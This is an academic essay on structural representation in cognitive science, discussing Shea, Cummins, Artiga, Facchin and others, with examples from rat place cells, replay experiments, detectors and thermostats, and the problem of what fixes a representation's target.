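In a structural representation, a relation between vehicles stands for a relation between the things those vehicles stand for. A system can therefore respond to a relation between vehicles without having a structural representation. For example, the more the two eyes turn inwards to look at an object, the nearer the object is. If one firing rate stands for the direction of the left eye and another for the direction of the right, a circuit can use the difference between the rates to guide a reach. The circuit responds to a relation between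 two vehicles, but on Shea's view that relation stands for the distance of the object, not for a relation between the two eye directions.

### What counts as success

Because Shea explains content through success at a task, he has to say what the task is without mentioning content. He calls it a **task function**, an outcome that an earlier or continuing process has helped to establish and that the system produces robustly, meaning from various starting points and despite some disturbance.

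Shea describes three such processes. Natural selection can favour an outcome because ancestors that produced it left more offspring. Learning can favour it because feedback, such as a reward, made the animal more likely to repeat what it did. An outcome can also help the animal survive to produce it again. All three may help explain why a rat returns to a place where it once found food. Shea allows deliberate design to play the same role for artefacts such as Cummins's toy car.

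Success in this sense need not be good. In *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2021), a reply to reviewers of the book, Shea counts both catching a falling child and stabbing someone in the heart as successful behaviour. Not every task needs representations, either. A frog whose brain has been destroyed in an experiment can apparently still wipe irritants from many parts of its body, using different limbs. If separate reflexes produce this behaviour, Shea says, the frog performs the task robustly without representing anything.

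Shea holds that when an exploited correspondence directly explains success at a task, the relation between two vehicles represents the corresponding relation in the world. Suppose the links among a rat's cells matched differences in brightness between places even better than they matched distances. Brightness would still be a poor candidate for the content, because it would help explain how the rat reached the food only through its connection with where things are. The requirement that the explanation be direct partly answers Cummins's worry about surplus interpretations. It helps less when relations contribute equally to success, and Shea accepts that some content is indeterminate.

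### Strengthening and weakening the match

An experimenter could test these conditions by making the correspondence closer or looser, holding everything else fixed, and seeing whether success rises or falls. Artiga, who distinguishes stricter and looser definitions of use, treats a positive result as evidence of exploitation. Shea uses the test to compare correspondences, and takes the one whose accuracy most directly affects success as the best candidate for the content.

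For example, Shea considers a 2016 experiment in which Constantinescu and colleagues trained people to change one cartoon bird into another by varying the lengths of its legs and neck. The distances between patterns in the participants' brain activity matched the distances between the birds. If one bird's legs are 3 units longer than another's and its neck is 4 units longer, the distance between the two birds is √(3² + 4²) = 5. If the brain's distances matched leg length alone, this pair would be only 3 apart, and two birds that differed only in the neck would be 0 apart. A closer match to leg length would therefore improve performance less than a closer match to both features, and a closer match to the overall size of the picture would hardly improve it. These predictions rest on reasoning, since nobody altered the participants' brain activity to test them.

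The toy car shows why everything else has to stay fixed. In Cummins's version, the turning wheels drive a pin along a slot in a card. The car does not detect its position after the start, so the spacing along the card determines when it turns. A second car might instead detect its position at every moment and move the pin to the matching point. Recutting the slot at random would make both cars crash. But if we stretched part of each car's card and adjusted the second car's detector so that each position on the track still led to the right steering instruction, the second car would drive as well as before. The first would turn at the wrong moments, because it was using the spacing.

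Gładziejewski and Miłkowski use the philosopher James Woodward's account of causation to support their claim that similarity is a cause of success. On this account, X causes Y if, in some circumstances, an intervention that changed only X would change Y. Here X is the degree of similarity between vehicle and target, and Y is the degree of success, such as how often a rat finds food. They imagine distorting the map in the brain of a rat that knows its maze, and expect the rat's performance to fall in proportion to the distortion.

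An obvious objection is that nobody can change the similarity without changing the map or the maze, so the map's own structure might seem to be the real cause. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski reply that the map's structure determines what the rat does, but not whether it succeeds. Suppose we test rats with each of two maps in each of two mazes:

| | Success in maze A | Success in maze B |
|---|---|---|
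| Map of maze A | 9 trials in 10 | 3 trials in 10 |
| Map of maze B | 3 trials in 10 | 9 trials in 10 |

Replacing the first map with the second lowers the score in maze A and raises it in maze B. Both maps average 6 out of 10 across the mazes, so the choice of map has no consistent effect by itself. But changing a mismatch between map and maze into a match always raises the score from 3 to 9.

This is a good reason to mention similarity when explaining success, but a weaker reason to count it as a further cause. We would see the same table if the map and the maze were two ordinary causes, each altering the other's effect, and "similarity" were a name for the favourable combinations. A key and its lock would also produce a table like this, although a key represents nothing. Whether or not similarity is a further cause, the causal argument needs other conditions, such as offline use or relation-sensitivity.

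### Place cells and a choice of routes

In a square arena, one of the **place cells** in a rat's hippocampus might fire only in the top right corner and another only halfway down the left side. Together, the cells indicate fairly well where the rat is, but this alone does not make them a map. For example, a rat could learn to press a lever whenever its corner cell fired, without using any relation between cells.

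The arrangement of place cells in the brain also doesn't resemble the arena. Neighbouring cells need not respond to neighbouring places, so the hippocampus lacks the orderly layout of V1. Shea instead relies on **co-activation**. Cells for nearby places tend to activate each other, probably because they fire one after another as the rat explores, which strengthens the links between them.

These links matter most when the rat is still. During rest and sleep, place cells fire in sequences that correspond to routes through the arena. Neuroscientists call this **replay** when the sequence follows a route the rat has already taken. Other sequences follow a route the rat is about to take. Shea supposes that the rat uses such sequences to plan, running through several routes to a reward and taking the one whose sequence finishes soonest.

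Suppose a rat can reach food in three steps, through places A and B, or in five, through C, D, E and F. Each step is 20 centimetres, so the routes are 60 and 100 centimetres long. Suppose also that activity in the rat's brain takes 10 milliseconds to pass from one cell to the next. An experimenter could rewire some of the connections between cells without changing the place at which each cell fires.

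| Links among the cells | Sequence through A | Sequence through C | Route chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 3 steps, 30 ms | 5 steps, 50 ms | Through A, which is shorter |
| B leads to the food cell only by way of three unrelated cells | 6 steps, 60 ms | 5 steps, 50 ms | Through C, which is longer |
| C leads straight to the food cell | 3 steps, 30 ms | 2 steps, 20 ms | Through C, expecting a short cut that does not exist |

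In the last two rows, the rat's cells still indicate correctly where it is at each moment. The rat chooses badly only because the links no longer match the layout of the arena. If rats do choose routes in this way, the hippocampus passes the intervention test, and Shea's theory implies that co-activation represents how near places are to each other.

The example assumes that every step covers the same distance, which may not be true. Dabaghian, Brandt and Frank (2014), in *Reconceiving the hippocampal map as a topological template*, recorded place cells while rats explored tracks that changed shape. The cells kept the order of the places along the track but did not follow changes in its measurements. If the links record only which places adjoin, a rat that counts steps can go wrong, because three steps of 50 centimetres make a longer route than five steps of 20. Shea can accommodate this,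 because he requires only an approximate match and takes the content to be whichever relation explains success. But the content might then be "next to" instead of a distance, and the theory would explain less about why rats choose short routes.

### Three ways to pick the shorter route

A rat could choose the shorter route and produce all the right sequences without using the relation between its place cells. In *Representation in Cognitive Function by Nicholas Shea*, Camp (2021) shows this by describing three systems that would make much the same choices.

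The first system keeps a list of pairs of places between which the rat has moved, such as "start to A" and "A to B". To plan, it joins pairs into routes, labels each route with the number of pairs it contains, and chooses the route with the smallest label. In the example, the labels are 3 and 5. Co-activation may have determined which pairs went onto the list, but the system doesn't use it to choose a route.

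Camp's second system replays whole sequences of cells and measures how long each sequence lasts, as in Shea's account. In the third, activity spreads from the cell for the starting place to all the cells linked with it, then to all the cells linked with those, rather than running through separate sequences. In the example, activity reaches the food cell at the third step, through B. By then the branch through C has only reached E, so it dies away, and the rat sets off towards A.

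Shea accepts much of this argument. The first system would not support his claim that co-activation represents nearness, yet it fits much of the evidence on replay that he cites. The second would contain structural representations, because it treats the delay between cells in the same way across many sequences, but Shea agrees with Camp that it would not count as a "cognitive map". Moving one dot on a paper map changes its distance from all the others at once, and only the third system relates its places to one another in anything like this way.

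Shea also mentions a rival account, the successor representation, which needs no sequences at the moment of choice. For each place, it stores an estimate of how soon the animal will reach other places from there. Suppose the stored figure starts at 1 and shrinks by a tenth with each step. If place A is two steps from the food and place C is four, their figures are 0.9² = 0.81 and 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66, and the rat only has to turn towards the place with the larger figure. Shea replies that these figures would be representations too, since the animal computes with them to perform a task. That seems right, but it defends only the general claim that the rat uses representations, not the claim that it uses co-activation to compare routes.

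### Experiments on replay

The closest evidence for planning comes from Pfeiffer and Foster's *Hippocampal place cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals* (2013). They recorded place cells in rats in an open arena. Before a rat set off for a goal, its place cells fired in brief sequences that tended to run from its current location to a goal it remembered. These sequences predicted where the rat went next even when that combination of start and goal was new, so they did more than repeat an earlier trip.

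However, Pfeiffer and Foster show that the sequences predict behaviour, not that they cause it. The rat might choose a route by some other means and then produce the matching sequence. Shea's model also requires the rat to compare routes, and a sequence that leads to the chosen goal does not show that the rat considered another route and rejected it for taking longer. Camp's first system could also link a new start to an old goal, by joining pairs from its list.

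Other researchers have intervened, mostly on **sharp-wave ripples**, short bursts of activity in the hippocampus that often accompany replay. *Selective suppression of hippocampal ripples impairs spatial memory* (2009) found that rats performed worse on a memory task when researchers eliminated ripples after training. A 2018 review, *The Role of Hippocampal Replay in Memory and Planning*, describes one such experiment. Rats learned where to find food in a maze with eight arms, and while they slept afterwards, researchers detected ripples and disrupted them with electrical stimulation. These rats learned more slowly than control rats that received stimulation outside ripples, so stimulation alone does not explain the difference. But disrupting ripples during sleep after training affects how a rat stores what it has learned, whereas Shea's model is about how it chooses a route.

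In *Awake Hippocampal Sharp-Wave Ripples Support Spatial Memory*, Jadhav, Kemere and colleagues (2012) interrupted ripples nearer to the moment of choice, while rats were awake and learning a task that required them to alternate between places. Of the 14 rats, ten were in experiments that combined recording with stimulation, in groups of six and four. This caused a specific deficit in learning and performance that lasted throughout training.

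This shows that awake ripples contribute to the task, but not what they do. Jadhav and colleagues note that researchers have proposed that awake replay helps with learning, retrieval and consolidation as well as with planning a path, and cutting ripples short might impair any of these. The intervention also stops the activity, whereas Shea's test would keep the activity and change only the relations within it.

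A later study, *Disruption of awake sharp-wave ripples does not affect memorization* (Deceuninck and Kloosterman, 2024), reports no such deficit when rats repeatedly had to learn new locations. This counts against the view that rats need awake ripples whenever they remember where to go. It doesn't rule out planning by replay, because disrupting ripples may leave some replay intact. *Replay without sharp wave ripples in a spatial memory task* (Widloski and Foster, 2025) reports replay both with and without ripples in male rats recorded in an open field. Whether a ripple occurred depended on which locations the replay depicted, not on where the rat was. This result also weakens the inference from the earlier deficits, since a ripple may do something that replay alone does not.

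These experiments therefore do not show that a rat uses the relation between its place cells to choose a route. Parra-Barrero and colleagues (2023), in *A map of spatial navigation for neuroscience*, write that researchers have a limited understanding of the computations that turn place-cell activity into behaviour. Shea cites newer evidence that offline sequences guide choices in humans, but he agrees with his critic John Krakauer that the case is "not yet conclusive".

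A more direct test would change the delays between place cells while leaving each cell firing at its usual location. Researchers can make comparable changes inside a language model, but making them in a living brain is much harder. In the example with two routes, the experimenter would slow the sequence through A from 10 to 20 milliseconds a step, so that it took 60 milliseconds, while the sequence through C still took 50. A rat that timed its sequences would now take the longer route through C. So would a rat that relied on spreading activity, because the activity through C would reach the food cell first. A rat that used a list of pairs would still count three steps through A and five through C, and would turn towards A.

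## Whether structural representations differ from detectors

A rat planning a route seems to be doing something quite different from a sensor that opens a garage door. Several philosophers nevertheless argue that any working detector is already a structural representation. If they are right, structure cannot separate representing from merely responding, which is largely what philosophers of mind wanted it for. Artiga points out that three claims are in tension:

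- Structural representations are clear cases of representation.
- Detectors are not clear cases of representation.
- Detectors are structural representations.

Artiga calls the challenged view **structuralism**. It holds that structural representations are a distinctive kind of representation, and clear cases of it, because a system exploits a structural correspondence.

One could give up the claim that detectors are not clear cases, but then a great many other things might get in too. The philosopher Fred Dretske defined what it is for a state V to indicate something T:

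P(T | V) > P(T).

Suppose a bat is near a cricket 1 per cent of the time, but 60 per cent of the time when a certain cell in the cricket is firing. The cell's firing then indicates that a bat is near. For a state to represent something, Dretske required that it indicate that thing and that evolution, learning or a designer put it to use because it does. Facchin, in *Structural representations do not meet the job description challenge*, observes that a gun's firing pin meets both requirements, although nobody thinks a gun contains a representation of its trigger. When the pin is touching the cartridge, someone has probably pulled the trigger, and gunmakers fit pins for that reason.

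### The case that detectors qualify

Morgan argues that detectors "just are" structural representations, and Gładziejewski and Miłkowski set out the argument using a thermostat. A strip of two metals bends as the room's temperature changes, switching the furnace on or off. The strip is a detector, but its possible shapes also correspond to the possible temperatures, and without this correspondence the thermostat apparently could not adapt to the room. Morgan also argues that structural representations occur in plants, so even if they are genuine representations, they are not distinctively mental.

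A detector with only two states is a harder case, because it has so little structure. The philosophers Gregory Nirshberg and Lawrence Shapiro argue that detectors and structural representations differ in degree. In their example, which Maley recounts, the spring in a scale stretches continuously with the weight hung on it. The spring is then replaced with one that stretches only in steps of 1 gram, then one that stretches in steps of 2 grams, and so on. Each replacement makes the scale less precise, but coarseness alone does not seem to stop it from being a structural representation. The last spring stretches in a single step, at 100 kilograms, so the scale only detects heavy objects, but by the same reasoning it is still a structural representation.

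Maley accepts this conclusion for the scale, provided that it cannot hold 200 kilograms and jump again, but not for every detector. A supermarket conveyor belt, for example, stops when the shopping reaches the end. One kind of detector measures the distance to the nearest item and switches when that distance is short enough. An engineer could easily make it more precise, for instance by having a lamp shine brighter the nearer the item is. Another kind shines a beam of light across the belt, and an item either breaks the beam or does not. Maley argues that a better detector would have no magnitude to measure here, because a carton of milk cannot be more or less present.

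But a carton can block half the beam, and a finer sensor could register that. Maley would presumably answer that such a sensor would measure how far the carton had moved into the beam, not whether it was present. If so, whether the detector counts depends partly on how we describe what it detects.

### Scrambling a thermostat

Ramsey regarded detectors as relays and structural representations as models. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski defend a distinction of this kind against Morgan, arguing that a thermostat does not depend on the order of its strip's shapes. They imagine altering the strip so that its shape at 33 °C is closer to its shape at 17 °C than to its shape at 34 °C. The thermostat would still work, as long as each temperature produced its own shape and each shape put the furnace into the right state. A map with its dots rearranged like this would be useless. Artiga makes a similar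 point about a light-sensitive cell, whose workings we could write out as a list of firing rates, light levels and effects.

Much scrambling would stop an ordinary thermostat from working, however. Suppose the furnace should run at 15 and 20 °C but not at 25 °C, and the strip bends by 1, 2 and 3 millimetres at these temperatures. The thermostat needs only a single contact that breaks the circuit at 2.5 millimetres. Now suppose the strip bends by 1 millimetre at 15 °C, 3 at 20 °C and 2 at 25 °C. The furnace has to run at 1 and 3 millimetres but not at 2, which no single cut-off can achieve. Someone would have to rebuild the thermostat with a separate response to each shape. The thought experiment therefore shows that a detector can work without ordered states, but not that ordinary thermostats make no use of the order.

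Gładziejewski and Miłkowski also argue that structural representations differ from detectors in what controls the system. They compare two people crossing a city. One has made the trip many times and turns left at the church and right at the second crossing. The other has never been there and follows satellite navigation. The surroundings determine what the first person does, as they do with a detector, whereas the second person's choices depend on what the device computes from its stored map. A structural representation gives a system this kind of internal control, which is why the system can also work offline.

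The process must resemble its target as well as being internally controlled. To illustrate both conditions, Gładziejewski and Miłkowski imagine a system without senses that behaves appropriately because its inner states change in step with its surroundings. They argue that only the resemblance could explain its success.

### Robots and a smoke alarm

In 2021, Facchin argued that some detectors meet all four of Gładziejewski's conditions on maps: resemblance, guidance by that resemblance, use in the target's absence and detection of error. Facchin based the resemblance on the timing of the shapes a thermostat's strip takes, rather than on their order. This match in timing was later named structural dynamics. If the room warms from 15 to 20 to 25 °C while the strip takes its shapes for 15, 25 and 20 °C, the strip will be wrong twice and the furnace will misbehave. Scrambling the sequence in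 time always does harm, so Facchin concluded that every system that relies on a detector exploits a match in timing.

But if each detection is correct, the timing of the firings automatically matches the timing of the things detected. Suppose a cricket's cell fires for two bats, ten minutes apart. The cricket escapes because it reacts to each bat, and it doesn't use the interval between them. The intervention test can't show whether the interval matters, because changing it would also make at least one of the firings late or early.

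Facchin's evidence for the other two conditions comes from robots. Harvey and colleagues used simulated evolution to design a neural network for a robot that had to follow a moving target. When the target was out of view, a noisy touch-sensitive unit kept feeding its output back to itself until the robot began to spin and search. Another robot, built by Bovet, compared the state of each sense with the state predicted from its other senses, and the difference drove its motors. In a T-shaped maze, where a touch signal marked the correct side, it learned to find a reward by relying on touch instead of vision.

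The spinning robot example fails as a reply to Gładziejewski and Miłkowski because the noise that starts the search does not resemble anything the target does. Facchin's imaginary smoke alarm is a better example. The alarm is on the ceiling of a building where fires also produce heavy, toxic fumes, which linger near the floor after the flames are out. Since these fumes never reach the alarm, its designer adds a capacitor, which stores charge while the fire burns and then keeps the alarm ringing. Suppose that for each minute of fire, the fumes take two minutes to clear and the capacitor stores enough charge for two minutes of ringing. After a five-minute fire, the fumes and the charge both last ten minutes. A timer can also correct false alarms by cutting off the ringing if no heat follows the smoke.

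In Facchin's view, the capacitor meets all four conditions but is obviously just a battery, so the conditions do not describe a representation's job. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski allow that a detector can be connected to its target through a common cause, here the fire. But once the fire is out, the charge runs down by itself at the same rate as the fumes clear. The capacitor is then very like their own system without senses, and it would be difficult to exclude the capacitor without excluding that system too.

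In *The many problems with S-representation (and how to solve them)*, Lee and Calder (2023) argue that the structural account of representation can meet both the conceptual and the empirical objections to it. They compare representations to pumps. Hearts and parts of the ocean's carbon cycle count as pumps because they move fluids mechanically, as ordinary pumps do. By the same reasoning, anything inside a system that does a map's job is a representation, even if it is also a detector.

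That seems a fair answer to the complaint that a detector could meet the conditions, since a detector can have another function as well. It is less clear that the answer works for the capacitor, which has only one level of charge at a time and no parts that stand for different parts of the fumes, and so is more like an hourglass than a map.

### Changing the subject

Facchin withdrew the 2021 argument for a closely related reason. In the 2024 paper that distinguishes four kinds of structural representation, Facchin writes that it was wrong to claim that detectors are structural maps, because no single state of a detector is structurally similar to its target. Facchin now holds that detectors have only structural dynamics and, if they are graded, structural spaces.

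Facchin also traces how the participants kept changing which kind of structure they were discussing. Ramsey denied that structural simulations are detectors. Morgan replied by treating structural spaces, or perhaps structural dynamics, as simulations. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski then questioned whether some structural spaces are structural representations, and Facchin's 2021 paper treated structural dynamics as maps.

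This explains how both sides could produce convincing examples, but it only partly answers the question that started the dispute. Learning that a thermostat has a structural space does not settle whether it represents the temperature, because it is still unclear whether having such a space makes anything a representation.

### Five definitions

Artiga also thinks the two sides misunderstood each other, but traces this to the word "exploit". He gives five definitions of structural representation, each stricter than the one before. All require a structural correspondence that helps explain a system's success.

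| What the definition requires | Mechanism that meets it | What the mechanism lacks |
|---|---|---|
| The system uses the vehicles | A cricket's on-off ultrasound cell | Use of the relation between "on" and "off" |
| It also uses the relation between them | Associative learning in bees | A component that responds to the relation |
| A component is sensitive to that relation | Synchronised firing that binds features | A variety of operations |
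| The system performs various mathematical operations on the vehicles | Matching a stored snapshot | Offline use |
| It also works offline | Route planning with place cells | |

Some crickets have cells that respond to the ultrasound that bats use to find prey. Artiga imagines such a cell with two states, "on" and "off", and a firing rate 50 times higher when it is on. He also supposes that ultrasound has 20,000 times the frequency of ordinary background noise. The relation "50 times higher" between the firing rates then corresponds to the relation "20,000 times higher" between the sounds. This correspondence meets the loosest definition, because the cricket escapes only if the right state occurs at the right time.

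To see whether the cricket uses the relation between the two rates, suppose the cell fires twice a second when off and 100 times a second when on, and the cricket flees whenever the rate exceeds 40. A drug then raises the "on" rate to 200, which doubles the ratio between the rates from 50 to 100. The sounds have not changed, so the ratios no longer correspond as they did. But the cricket escapes as often as before, because 200 is above 40, just as 100 was. A drug that brought the two rates too close together would do harm, but only because the cricket could no longer tell "on" from "off".

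Bees use the links between states as well as the states themselves. They learn to extend their tongues at an odour that regularly comes with sugar, and they link sugar with colours and odours more easily than with other stimuli. Pigeons link food more easily with a light than with a tone, and danger more easily with a tone. Artiga suggests that this kind of learning is for finding causal connections. He imagines a child who paints all the flowers in a garden pink, so that the local bees learn to associate pink with nectar, while bees near a field of sunflowers learn to associate yellow with it. When the paint disappears, the garden bees can no longer find nectar reliably. The sunflower bees do better because the link in their brains matches a lasting link in the world. But the link in the brain may just connect two detectors, without any third component that responds to the link's strength.

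Such a component may exist in vision. When someone sees a yellow circle and a green square, different parts of the brain process the colours and the shapes, yet the person does not confuse them with a green circle and a yellow square. One hypothesis is that cells responding to features of the same object fire in synchrony. Kreiter and Singer recorded from two cells in area MT of an awake macaque. The cells fired in synchrony when a single bar crossed the parts of the visual field they responded to, but not when two separate bars did. If other neurons respond to this synchrony, the brain can use "fires in synchrony with" to stand for "belongs to the same object as". The role of synchrony is still uncertain, however, and on this hypothesis it only ever stands for that one relation.

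Many animals find food again by storing a snapshot of the view from where they ate and moving so as to reduce the difference between the snapshot and what they see. In one model for bees, the brain averages the directions of the landmarks and compares the average in the snapshot with the current one. Suppose one landmark is 10 metres north of the food and another 10 metres east. If we write each direction as an arrow of length 1, giving its eastward part and then its northward part, the average at the food is

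½[(0, 1) + (1, 0)] = (0.5, 0.5).

From 10 metres south of the food, one landmark is still due north but the other is now to the north-east, so the average is

½[(0, 1) + (0.71, 0.71)] ≈ (0.35, 0.85).

Subtracting the stored average from the current one gives (−0.15, 0.35), which points mostly north, towards the food. At 5 metres the difference shrinks to about (−0.05, 0.22), and at the food it is zero. The difference between two vehicles therefore stands for how the bee's position differs from the food's, and calculating it takes several operations. But the current view drives the comparison. Only the planning rat, if it really compares routes before setting out, uses its vehicles without input from the current view.

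### Artiga's dilemma

Artiga argues that structuralists who adopt one of the two loosest definitions must count the cricket's cell, or at least a pair of connected detectors, as a structural representation. If they adopt a stricter definition, the extra conditions may be what makes the mechanism look like a representation. The cricket and the planning rat both exploit a correspondence, but only the rat is a clear case of representation. Our ability to represent what is far away or does not exist is an independent reason to think that dealing with absent things matters. Artiga therefore suspects that offline use, rather than the correspondence, makes a mechanism a representation.

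The argument against loose definitions is convincing, but the one against strict definitions is weaker. Flour is in both bread and wallpaper paste, but that doesn't mean it contributes nothing to making something bread. If a rat's place cells fired offline in an order unrelated to its surroundings, the rat might still choose the shortest sequence. But its choice would be no better than a guess, and we would have little reason to say that the sequences stood for routes. Offline use matters in the planning rat because the correspondence still holds for places where the rat is not.

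Artiga accepts that a correspondence can help to explain success, but he doubts that this makes anything a representation. A structuralist can answer that it does so when combined with offline use, but this claim is weaker than structuralism, which holds that exploiting the correspondence is enough by itself.

Artiga also worries that the extra conditions do not belong together. A useful scientific category usually picks out properties that tend to occur together, as having feathers and laying eggs do in birds. Relation-sensitivity, varied operations and offline use seem to occur separately. Synchronised firing has only relation-sensitivity, while snapshot matching has relation-sensitivity and varied operations but not offline use. An animal's daily body clock can keep time for days without light, so even a detector of the time of day can work offline.

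These examples show that the conditions can occur separately, but a few hand-picked mechanisms cannot show how often they do. Relation-sensitivity and offline planning may also tend to go together, because an animal that plans without input from its surroundings has only its own states to use, so it has to get the relations among places from relations among those states. The body clock is not a counterexample, because it keeps time without comparing alternatives.

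### Analog, organised and structural representations

Maley avoids Artiga's dilemma by separating the type of a representation from the way a system uses it. Maley equates structural representation with **analog representation**, in which one magnitude stands for another and rises or falls with it. The height of the liquid in a thermometer tracks temperature over time. The shade of grey in a black-and-white photograph tracks the brightness of the scene across two spatial dimensions. An array of thermometers spread over a region would make a heat map, so the main difference between a thermometer and a map is the number of dimensions.

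This makes the thermostat's strip structural, and perhaps also the cricket's cell, since ultrasound varies in loudness. But Maley does not try to explain what makes something a representation. A statue in Maley's office probably warms and cools with the air around it, but Maley denies that it represents the temperature. The thesis therefore implies only that many detectors are structural if they are representations.

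Mallory, in *Representation in LLMs*, accepts Maley's case for defining these correspondences by homomorphism instead of isomorphism, but not the claim that analog and structural representation are the same. For Mallory, an analog system becomes structural only when it computes with the relations between its vehicles. Adding dimensions to the vehicles does not make the system structural unless some operation is sensitive to them. For example, a thermometer that switches on a fan at 30 °C uses only one height at a time. A device that connects thermometers in two rooms and opens a vent whenever one column is taller than the other computes with the relation "taller than", which stands for "hotter than".

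In *Organized Representations Forming a Computationally Useful Processing Structure*, Shea draws the line in much the same place and defines "organised", the term applied earlier to the bees' dances. A family of representations is **organised** if a single rule assigns similar contents to similar vehicles. Paul Revere's warning signal of 1775, one lantern if the British army came by land and two if it came by sea, was not organised, because the number of lanterns had no systematic connection with the route. If a brighter lantern had meant a larger army, the code would have been organised but, like the dances, not structural, because no relation between two brightnesses would have stood for anything. Shea thinks most standard examples of detectors are organised.

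When representations are organised, a single mechanism can handle the whole family, including new cases. Even if bees had never danced for nectar 400 metres away, the same rule would send them the right distance. Shea adds that organisation makes some computations easy. Suppose neurons represent the number of items in a group by firing ten times a second for each item. If one neuron fires at 20 for two items and another at 30 for three, a third can add the rates and fire at 50, which stands for five. The relation between 20 and 30 does not stand for anything in this example.

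But the order of the rates still matters. Suppose we swapped two of the codes, so that 50 stood for three items and 30 for five. Each rate would still stand for one number, but two items and three items would now produce 20 + 50 = 70, which stands for seven. Scrambling the vehicles can therefore ruin a system's performance even when, on Shea's account, the system contains no structural representation. The scrambling test that Gładziejewski and Miłkowski applied to the thermostat can show that a system depends on the order of its states, but it cannot distinguish an organised family from a structural representation. Telling them apart requires finding out whether the system responds to a relation between vehicles, and whether that relation stands for a relation between the things they represent.

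## What fixes a structure's target and what counts as error

The relations among a rat's place cells can match the relations among places in many different mazes, so we cannot identify which maze the cells represent just by finding a match. Cummins met this problem in 1989, when his theory of simulation gave him no way to decide whether a simulation represented a shop's mugs or their handles. In *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes* (1996), he started again by asking what makes a representation wrong.

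### Targets and contents

Cummins imagines a chess program near the end of a game. To choose a move, the program needs a description of the board as it would stand three moves later. It builds an array that assigns pieces to squares, but the array describes a different position, a stalemate, so the program rejects the move. The target is the position that would follow the three moves, because the program treats the array as a description of that position. The content is the position the array describes, and error is a mismatch between target and content.

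Suppose a printer puts an accurate street map of Sydney inside a cover marked "New York", and a visitor uses it in Manhattan. The map's structure fits Sydney, so Sydney is its content. Its target is New York, because the visitor is using it to navigate that city. The visitor gets lost, but the error lies in applying the map to New York rather than in the map itself, which someone in Sydney could use unchanged.

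Lee and Calder describe a similar case where a rat learns one maze and then has to run another. Its map's target is the new maze, and the map's content is the old one. They measure the map's accuracy by how much the two mazes overlap. If each maze has twelve passages and nine of them join the same places in both, the map is accurate for three-quarters of the passages.

Error in this sense differs from falsehood. Cummins imagines a student who has learned, correctly, that people recognise letters more easily in words than alone. The same is true of letters in pronounceable nonsense words. When an exam asks which statement best describes the whole effect, the student picks the one about words, which is true but is the wrong answer. Conversely, a planner who wants to know how traffic would flow if a bridge closed needs a map without the bridge, and using an up-to-date map would be an error.

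Cummins uses the word **intender** for a mechanism whose function is to represent a particular thing. A chess program might have a variable called "current position" and treat whatever array it stores there as the current board. The actual state of the game determines which position is the target. Intenders also explain how the same representation can be right when one mechanism uses it and wrong when another does. When Pavlov's dog hears a bell, it represents food. This is not an error if the mechanism's function is to represent what is about to happen, but it is if the function is to represent the current sound.

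### What structure leaves open

Facchin singles out Cummins's book as the one clear case of an author using structural maps to answer the content question. Structure is much less help in choosing a target. Suppose a diagram shows three dots in a row, with a line from dot 1 to dot 2 and another from dot 2 to dot 3. A railway runs from Ashford to Birch to Cedar. There are six ways to pair the dots with the stations, and two of them preserve the relation "next to":

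1 → Ashford, 2 → Birch, 3 → Cedar

1 → Cedar, 2 → Birch, 3 → Ashford

Dot 2 has to stand for Birch, but either end of the diagram can stand for either end of the line. The diagram fits every other railway with three stations equally well, and a row of three houses too. Newman had to invent relations to get his surplus of matches, but the diagram has surplus matches even with "next to", which is a perfectly natural relation.

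More structure removes some of these rivals. If the gaps between stations are 2 and 5 kilometres and the gaps between dots are 2 and 5 centimetres, only the first pairing keeps everything to scale. A plan of a railway with hundreds of stations is unlikely to fit another railway by chance. But if a builder puts up two housing estates from the same drawing, a plan of one will fit the other however detailed it is.

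Partial matches make the difficulty worse. Segundo-Ortin and Hutto point out in *Similarity-Based Cognition* that a map of Sydney may also mirror New York to some degree. If mirroring alone determined content, the map would seem to represent both cities.

### Rival ways to fix the target

Something besides structure must therefore fix the target. The candidates give different results when we compare two rats. Lee and Calder's rat learned maze A and is now in maze B. The other is a duplicate with the same brain but no past, which a chance lightning strike has just created in maze B.

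| What fixes the target | Target for the trained rat | Target for the duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| The history that gave the mapping system its function | Maze B, if the function is to map wherever the rat is | None |
| The cause of the map | Maze A | None |
| The task at hand | Maze B | Maze B |

**Teleosemantics** explains representation by biological function, and explains function by a history of natural selection and, in many versions, learning. Its advantage is that it sets a standard that present behaviour can fail to meet. If a visual system has the function of representing the layout of nearby objects, that layout is still its target when fog makes the system wrong every time. But the standard can be imprecise. As Segundo-Ortin and Hutto note, a frog's history explains why it snaps at small dark dots but doesn't settle whether its visual system represents dots, flies or food.

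The duplicate is a more fundamental objection. In the usual story, lightning in a swamp creates a person known as Swampman. The challenge, as Papineau (2022) puts it in *Swampman, Teleosemantics and Kind Essences*, is that such a creature would surely represent its surroundings although it has no history of selection. Papineau answers by appealing to the structure of natural kinds. According to Richmond (2023), in *What really lives in the swamp?*, others reply that representation is a scientific kind and that such an unrealistic creature can teach us nothing about it.

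That reply is fair if the aim is to describe the animals scientists study. Still, the duplicate rat would choose the same routes as the original, and rewiring its place cells would disrupt its choices in the same way, so history seems unnecessary for explaining how it reaches the food. History does help explain why reaching the food counts as success and running into a wall does not. Shea accepts that a newly formed duplicate would have no content, because none of its behaviour would yet have the kind of history that makes an outcome its task.

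Causal contact best explains what a structure represents when two possible targets are exactly alike, like the two shop branches with identical sales. It explains why, when two rats are in identical mazes, each rat's map represents its own maze. But a state can't simply represent whatever causes it. Suppose a horse on a dark night causes someone to think "cow". If the thought represented whatever caused it, it would be about cows or horses, and so it would be correct. The philosopher Jerry Fodor named this the **disjunction problem**.

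The trained rat is also a problem for the causal view, because maze A caused its map but it is using the map in maze B. A defender could say that the target is whatever is acting on the rat now, but this does not fit planning. Segundo-Ortin and Hutto describe an experiment by Johnson and Redish (2007) in which rats often paused at a junction where a wrong turn meant running about 3 metres before the next chance. While a rat stood still, its place cells fired in a sequence for one side and then in a sequence for the other, whichever way it was facing. If these sequences are about the two paths, the rat's present location cannot explain why.

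The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith takes a map's target to be whatever someone or something uses it to deal with. This gives the natural answer for both the trained rat and the duplicate, and it fits the visitor in New York. It has trouble with representations that nobody is using. People can picture a childhood home that no longer exists, with no plan to go anywhere. Place cells also replay routes during sleep, including routes through mazes the rat may never enter again. Storing a memory could count as the use, but that leaves open which maze the memory is of, and the obvious answer is the maze that caused it.

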